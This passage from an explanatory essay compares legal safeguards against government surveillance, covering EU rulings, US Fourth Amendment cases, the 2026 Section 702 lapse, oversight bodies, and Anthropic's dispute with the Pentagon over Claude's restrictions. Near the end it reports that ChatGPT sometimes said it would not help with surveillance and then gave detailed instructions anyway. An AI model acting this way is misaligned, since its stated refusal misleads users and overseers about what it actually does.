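Courts can also set different retention periods for different people. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled on an EU law under which governments kept airline passengers' records for five years. It held that after six months they must delete the records of passengers with no apparent link to terrorism or serious crime. The Court noted that at least five out of six people the automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. It also barred self-learning AI that could change the criteria for flagging passengers without human review.

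### Live face recognition under the EU AI Act

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for particular missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking. They may use it to act against a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

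A country has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, except in an emergency, when police have 24 hours to apply. If the judge or authority refuses, police must stop and delete the results. Police must also assess the effect on people's rights and register the system, and they can't make a decision that harms someone based on a match alone.

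A credible plan to attack a stadium with drones could meet the terrorism exception, but a general worry about drones could not. The ban limits how police use cameras but doesn't stop a city from installing them, so a later government could expand their use just by changing the law. The Act also exempts national security and military work. Its rules for searching recorded video are looser, so police who miss a suspect live may be able to find the same face in the footage an hour later.

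### Records that companies hold

Under American constitutional law, the first question is whether the police have carried out a "search". If they have, the Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant, which a judge can issue only after finding probable cause. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people have no protected privacy in records they give to a bank or a telephone company. This third-party doctrine left most digital records open to the police without a warrant, because almost every online service is a third party.

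In *Carpenter v United States* (2018) the Court made an exception. Police had obtained 127 days of location records from a suspect's phone company without a warrant. The justices held, by five votes to four, that this was a search, because the records revealed so much and people cannot carry a phone without creating them.

The Court extended the exception on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v United States*. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a geofence warrant, which makes a company identify phones that were near a place at a certain time. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the warrant covered everyone within 150 metres. Google's Location History feature could place a phone to within about 20 metres every two minutes. Google gave police more detail about fewer people at each stage, and finally three names,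 including Okello Chatrie's.

The government argued that two hours of data revealed little and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the feature on. Six justices disagreed. Justice Kagan wrote that people carry smartphones to use what is on them, so they don't give up constitutional protection by accepting an app's terms. Justice Alito dissented, writing that the records covered a short time around a public place and that Chatrie had opted in to sharing them.

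The Court left open whether a geofence warrant can ever be valid. The geofence in *Chatrie* covered more than 70,000 square metres of a busy area, and the trial judge found that police lacked probable cause against each person inside it. According to EFF, a federal appeals court had ruled in 2024 that the Constitution forbids such warrants altogether.

Google had meanwhile solved much of the problem by moving location histories from its servers to people's phones, where a geofence warrant to Google can't reach them. Other apps still collect location data centrally. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep customers' locations.

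*Chatrie* was about police demanding data, so it doesn't settle whether an agency needs a warrant to buy the same data from a broker. It doesn't settle the question for licence-plate cameras either, because they record cars on public roads. But the majority thought that even two hours of movements could reveal deeply private activities, which will help anyone who challenges a search of a month's sightings.

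### What Section 702 permits

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act shows how several of these safeguards work together. The 2008 law lets intelligence agencies make American communications and cloud companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. As *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains, each year a special court that sits in secret approves certifications that set the scope of the collection. The agencies don't need a warrant for each target. There were about 292,000 targets in 2024, according to official statistics. The law probably also covers foreigners' conversations with American chatbots, because its definition of a provider includes companies that store and process data for the public.

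Suppose the agencies target Karim, an engineer in Dubai who they think works with hackers. When his cousin Nadia in Ohio emails him, her messages enter the database too. An FBI agent can later search it for Nadia's name without asking a judge, although the agent would need a warrant to intercept her email directly.

Few people dispute that the collection is useful. The government says the collection contributes to most articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026). Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress that it had helped to disrupt terrorist attacks, respond to ransomware and find Chinese hackers in a network used by a major transport hub. But these successes came from watching foreigners, and most of the argument is about searches for Americans.

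### Misuse and reform

According to *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, by the pseudonymous writer Locke Step, a court counted more than 278,000 improper FBI searches in an April 2022 opinion. FBI staff had searched for information about people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

The FBI made about 3 million searches for Americans in the year to November 2021, and the government said that more than half were for possible victims of foreign hackers who were attacking critical infrastructure. The FBI may search for victims to warn them, but the searches still bring up their private messages.

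In 2021 the FBI changed its software so that agents no longer searched Section 702 data by default, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. A 2024 law made several such changes compulsory, banned searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, and extended Section 702 for two years. The official count of searches fell to about 57,000 in the year to November 2023 and about 5,500 in 2024.

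Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that FBI director Kash Patel has told Congress that more than 99% of the searches now follow the rules. But in March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. Unlogged searches don't appear in the annual count or the 99% figure. Because 2021 included large batches of searches, the number has probably fallen since then, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

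The court approved another year of collection anyway, and the government has kept its ruling secret. Officials were supposed to review the ruling for release within 180 days, a period that ended on September 13, according to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. Two senators demanded an explanation by November 6.

### Whether a judge should approve each search

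The government argues that it lawfully collected the messages under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, so it needs no warrant to search them. Critics answer that a person loses her privacy when an agent searches for her name, and that nobody has yet shown a judge any reason to suspect her. In 2019, a federal appeals court held that such a search is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which supports the critics. In *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained*, published by the Brennan Center, Goitein (2026) argues that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and that reform is overdue.

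Requiring a warrant doesn't guarantee that the application for it is accurate. The FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, went before a judge and still contained 17 significant errors and omissions. Locke Step argues that this case favours warrants, because investigators could count the errors only by checking a sworn application line by line. A log entry is unsworn and contains far less to check.

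The better objection is that the FBI may need to search for victims, whom it has no probable cause to suspect of anything. If hackers attack a hospital, for example, the FBI may want to search for the hospital's address at once. To address this, a 2024 House amendment included exceptions for emergencies, consent and some cybersecurity searches, but it failed on a 212 to 212 tie. The court's workload would also be much smaller than it once would have been. No court could have reviewed 3 million searches a year, but 5,500 is about 15 a day, and the exceptions would remove some of those. Unlogged searches would add to the total, but if the court couldn't keep up with them, we would at least learn how many there are.

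### The renewal that failed in 2026

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. President Trump, who had called for abolishing the law two years earlier, wanted to extend it unchanged. After a five-year extension failed in the House, Congress extended the deadline by ten days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026).

On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 to renew Section 702 until 2029. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the bill would have required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans and the intelligence director's office to review them monthly, and it would have made knowing violations a crime. It had no warrant requirement and included an unrelated ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up.

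A last attempt at a three-week extension failed in the House by 198 votes to 218. According to Locke Step, Democrats refused to support any extension unless Trump withdrew Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting intelligence director, and 19 Republicans voted no because the bill didn't require warrants. The law lapsed on June 12.

Collection continued because the law lets the agencies keep collecting until the court's current certifications expire on March 17, 2027, nine months after the lapse. Some carriers had warned that they might stop cooperating, but Jay Clayton, now the intelligence director, testified in November that the number of messages collected hadn't fallen substantially. He still wanted a quick renewal in case companies began to refuse.

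The leaders of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general have asked Congress to act on Section 702 by December 9. Supporters want to add its renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year since 1961. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, objects that this would renew the programme just before a new Democratic majority takes over and probably reforms it. More than two dozen civil liberties groups agree. They add that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" for the government to analyse Americans' data, in a letter quoted in Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* As of November 18, negotiators hadn't decided whether to include the renewal in the defence bill.

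The sunset clause has therefore given critics leverage, and earlier renewals brought reforms, but it has not yet stopped any collection. If the certifications expired on the same day as the law, the agencies would be under much more pressure to accept limits, but a dispute over an appointment would also be far more dangerous.

### Who watches the agencies

When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported on Section 702 in 2023, three of its five members recommended requiring court approval for searches for Americans. In January 2025 the White House dismissed those three members, all Democrats, leaving one Republican on a board that needs three members for a quorum.

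Without a quorum, the board can't start new investigations or issue reports in its own name. Two of the dismissed members sued, and a federal judge ruled in their favour in May 2025, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold that summer. Critics were still quoting the 2023 report in the 2026 debate, including in *Congress Still Has a Chance To Curb Section 702 Surveillance Abuses* (Tuccille, 2026). Inspectors general audit how agencies handle cyber threat data, and the president also fired about 17 of them in January 2025.

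Britain's equivalent is harder to remove and has more power. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's interception warrant normally needs approval from a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads these judges and has inspectors who visit the agencies and check their records. The prime minister appoints the commissioner on the recommendation of senior judges and ministers. Removing the commissioner takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament, except on narrow grounds such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence.

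The American board could only examine a programme and advise. A British judge can refuse a warrant, but has to rely heavily on what the agency discloses. MI5 told the commissioner about its deletion problems only in 2019, years after its staff learned of them. Parliament can also narrow the commissioner's role, and in 2024 it relaxed the rules for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Even so, the British model seems clearly better at surviving a hostile government, because the prime minister can't simply dismiss the commissioner.

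### Rights without remedies

People rarely learn that an intelligence agency has monitored them, which makes it hard to sue. In *Clapper v Amnesty International*, decided about three months before the Snowden leaks began in 2013, journalists, lawyers and rights groups challenged Section 702. The US Supreme Court dismissed the case because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted their messages.

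Criminal defendants have a better chance of challenging surveillance, since prosecutors are supposed to tell them when evidence comes from Section 702. A federal judge in Brooklyn ruled that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching for one US resident's messages without a warrant, but she let prosecutors keep the evidence. The evidence against Chatrie will probably be admitted too, because American courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, even a defective one. Justice Alito wrote that the majority's ruling would not change the outcome of the case. Both rulings may still protect other people later.

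Anyone in Britain who believes an agency has monitored them unlawfully can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without first proving it. The tribunal can examine secret files, order deletion and award compensation. It usually doesn't tell people who lose whether the agencies monitored them lawfully or not at all, which is unsatisfying, although a judge has looked at the files.

### When a company says no

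Companies sometimes refuse work that the law might allow. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon had used a special version of Claude under these restrictions since March 2025, and in July 2025 it agreed to a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

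The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to declare the company a supply chain risk or to treat it as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

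Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address the surveillance of Americans that AI makes possible. It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

According to the radio station WFMD, the Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman called illegal. It objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that commanders can't plan around a critical product if its maker reserves control over lawful uses. Elected officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for such decisions.

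The two sides disagreed mainly about surveillance that might be legal. For example, an agency could buy location data from a broker and ask a model to list everyone who attended three particular protests. *Chatrie* didn't forbid such a purchase, so "all lawful uses" might allow this, while Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would probably prohibit it. If Congress closed that legal gap, the contract clause would matter much less.

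Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She noted that a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Anthropic in an email about a contract, "we are very close here".

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic had said that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that these restrictions would block authorised work. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns Anthropic's actions, not its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label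 Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The judges also emphasised different facts about control. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. That addresses the fear of sabotage during an operation, but Anthropic still trains the next model and decides what that model will refuse.

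For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider ban. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

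The refusal was a weak safeguard from the start. The restriction existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a whistleblower or a journalist. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Refusals by the model are also unreliable. Hussain found that ChatGPT sometimes said it would not help with surveillance and then gave detailed instructions anyway.

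Refusing can also be expensive. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Seventeen former national security officials warned that companies will hesitate to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The dispute did make the Pentagon's terms public, which gave Congress and voters a chance to object.

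### How each safeguard has held

| Safeguard | Evidence | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity and proportionality tests | The EU's Court of Justice struck down a law on keeping everyone's metadata | Rulings come years late, and exceptions for security grow |
| Purpose limitation | German prosecutors apologised for using Covid data, but only after police had it | Another law allows the new use, or officials ignore the rule |
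| Warrants | *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* extended them to phone location records | Agencies buy the data, or search what they already hold |
| Retention limits | Britain removed over 1.7 million DNA profiles; MI5 kept data unlawfully for years | Copies survive in systems that nobody checks |
| Sunset clauses | Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection continued | Congress renews the power, or old approvals outlast it |
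| Independent oversight bodies | The American board lost its quorum in 2025; British judges can refuse warrants | The government dismisses members, or agencies withhold facts |
| Public reporting | Official counts show far fewer FBI searches for Americans | Staff don't log some searches, and critical rulings stay secret |
| Remedies | A US judge found a violation but admitted the evidence; Britain's tribunal can inspect secret files | People don't know that anyone monitored them, or win without benefiting |
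| Company refusals | Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost its Pentagon work | Another supplier accepts, and the company can't detect a breach |
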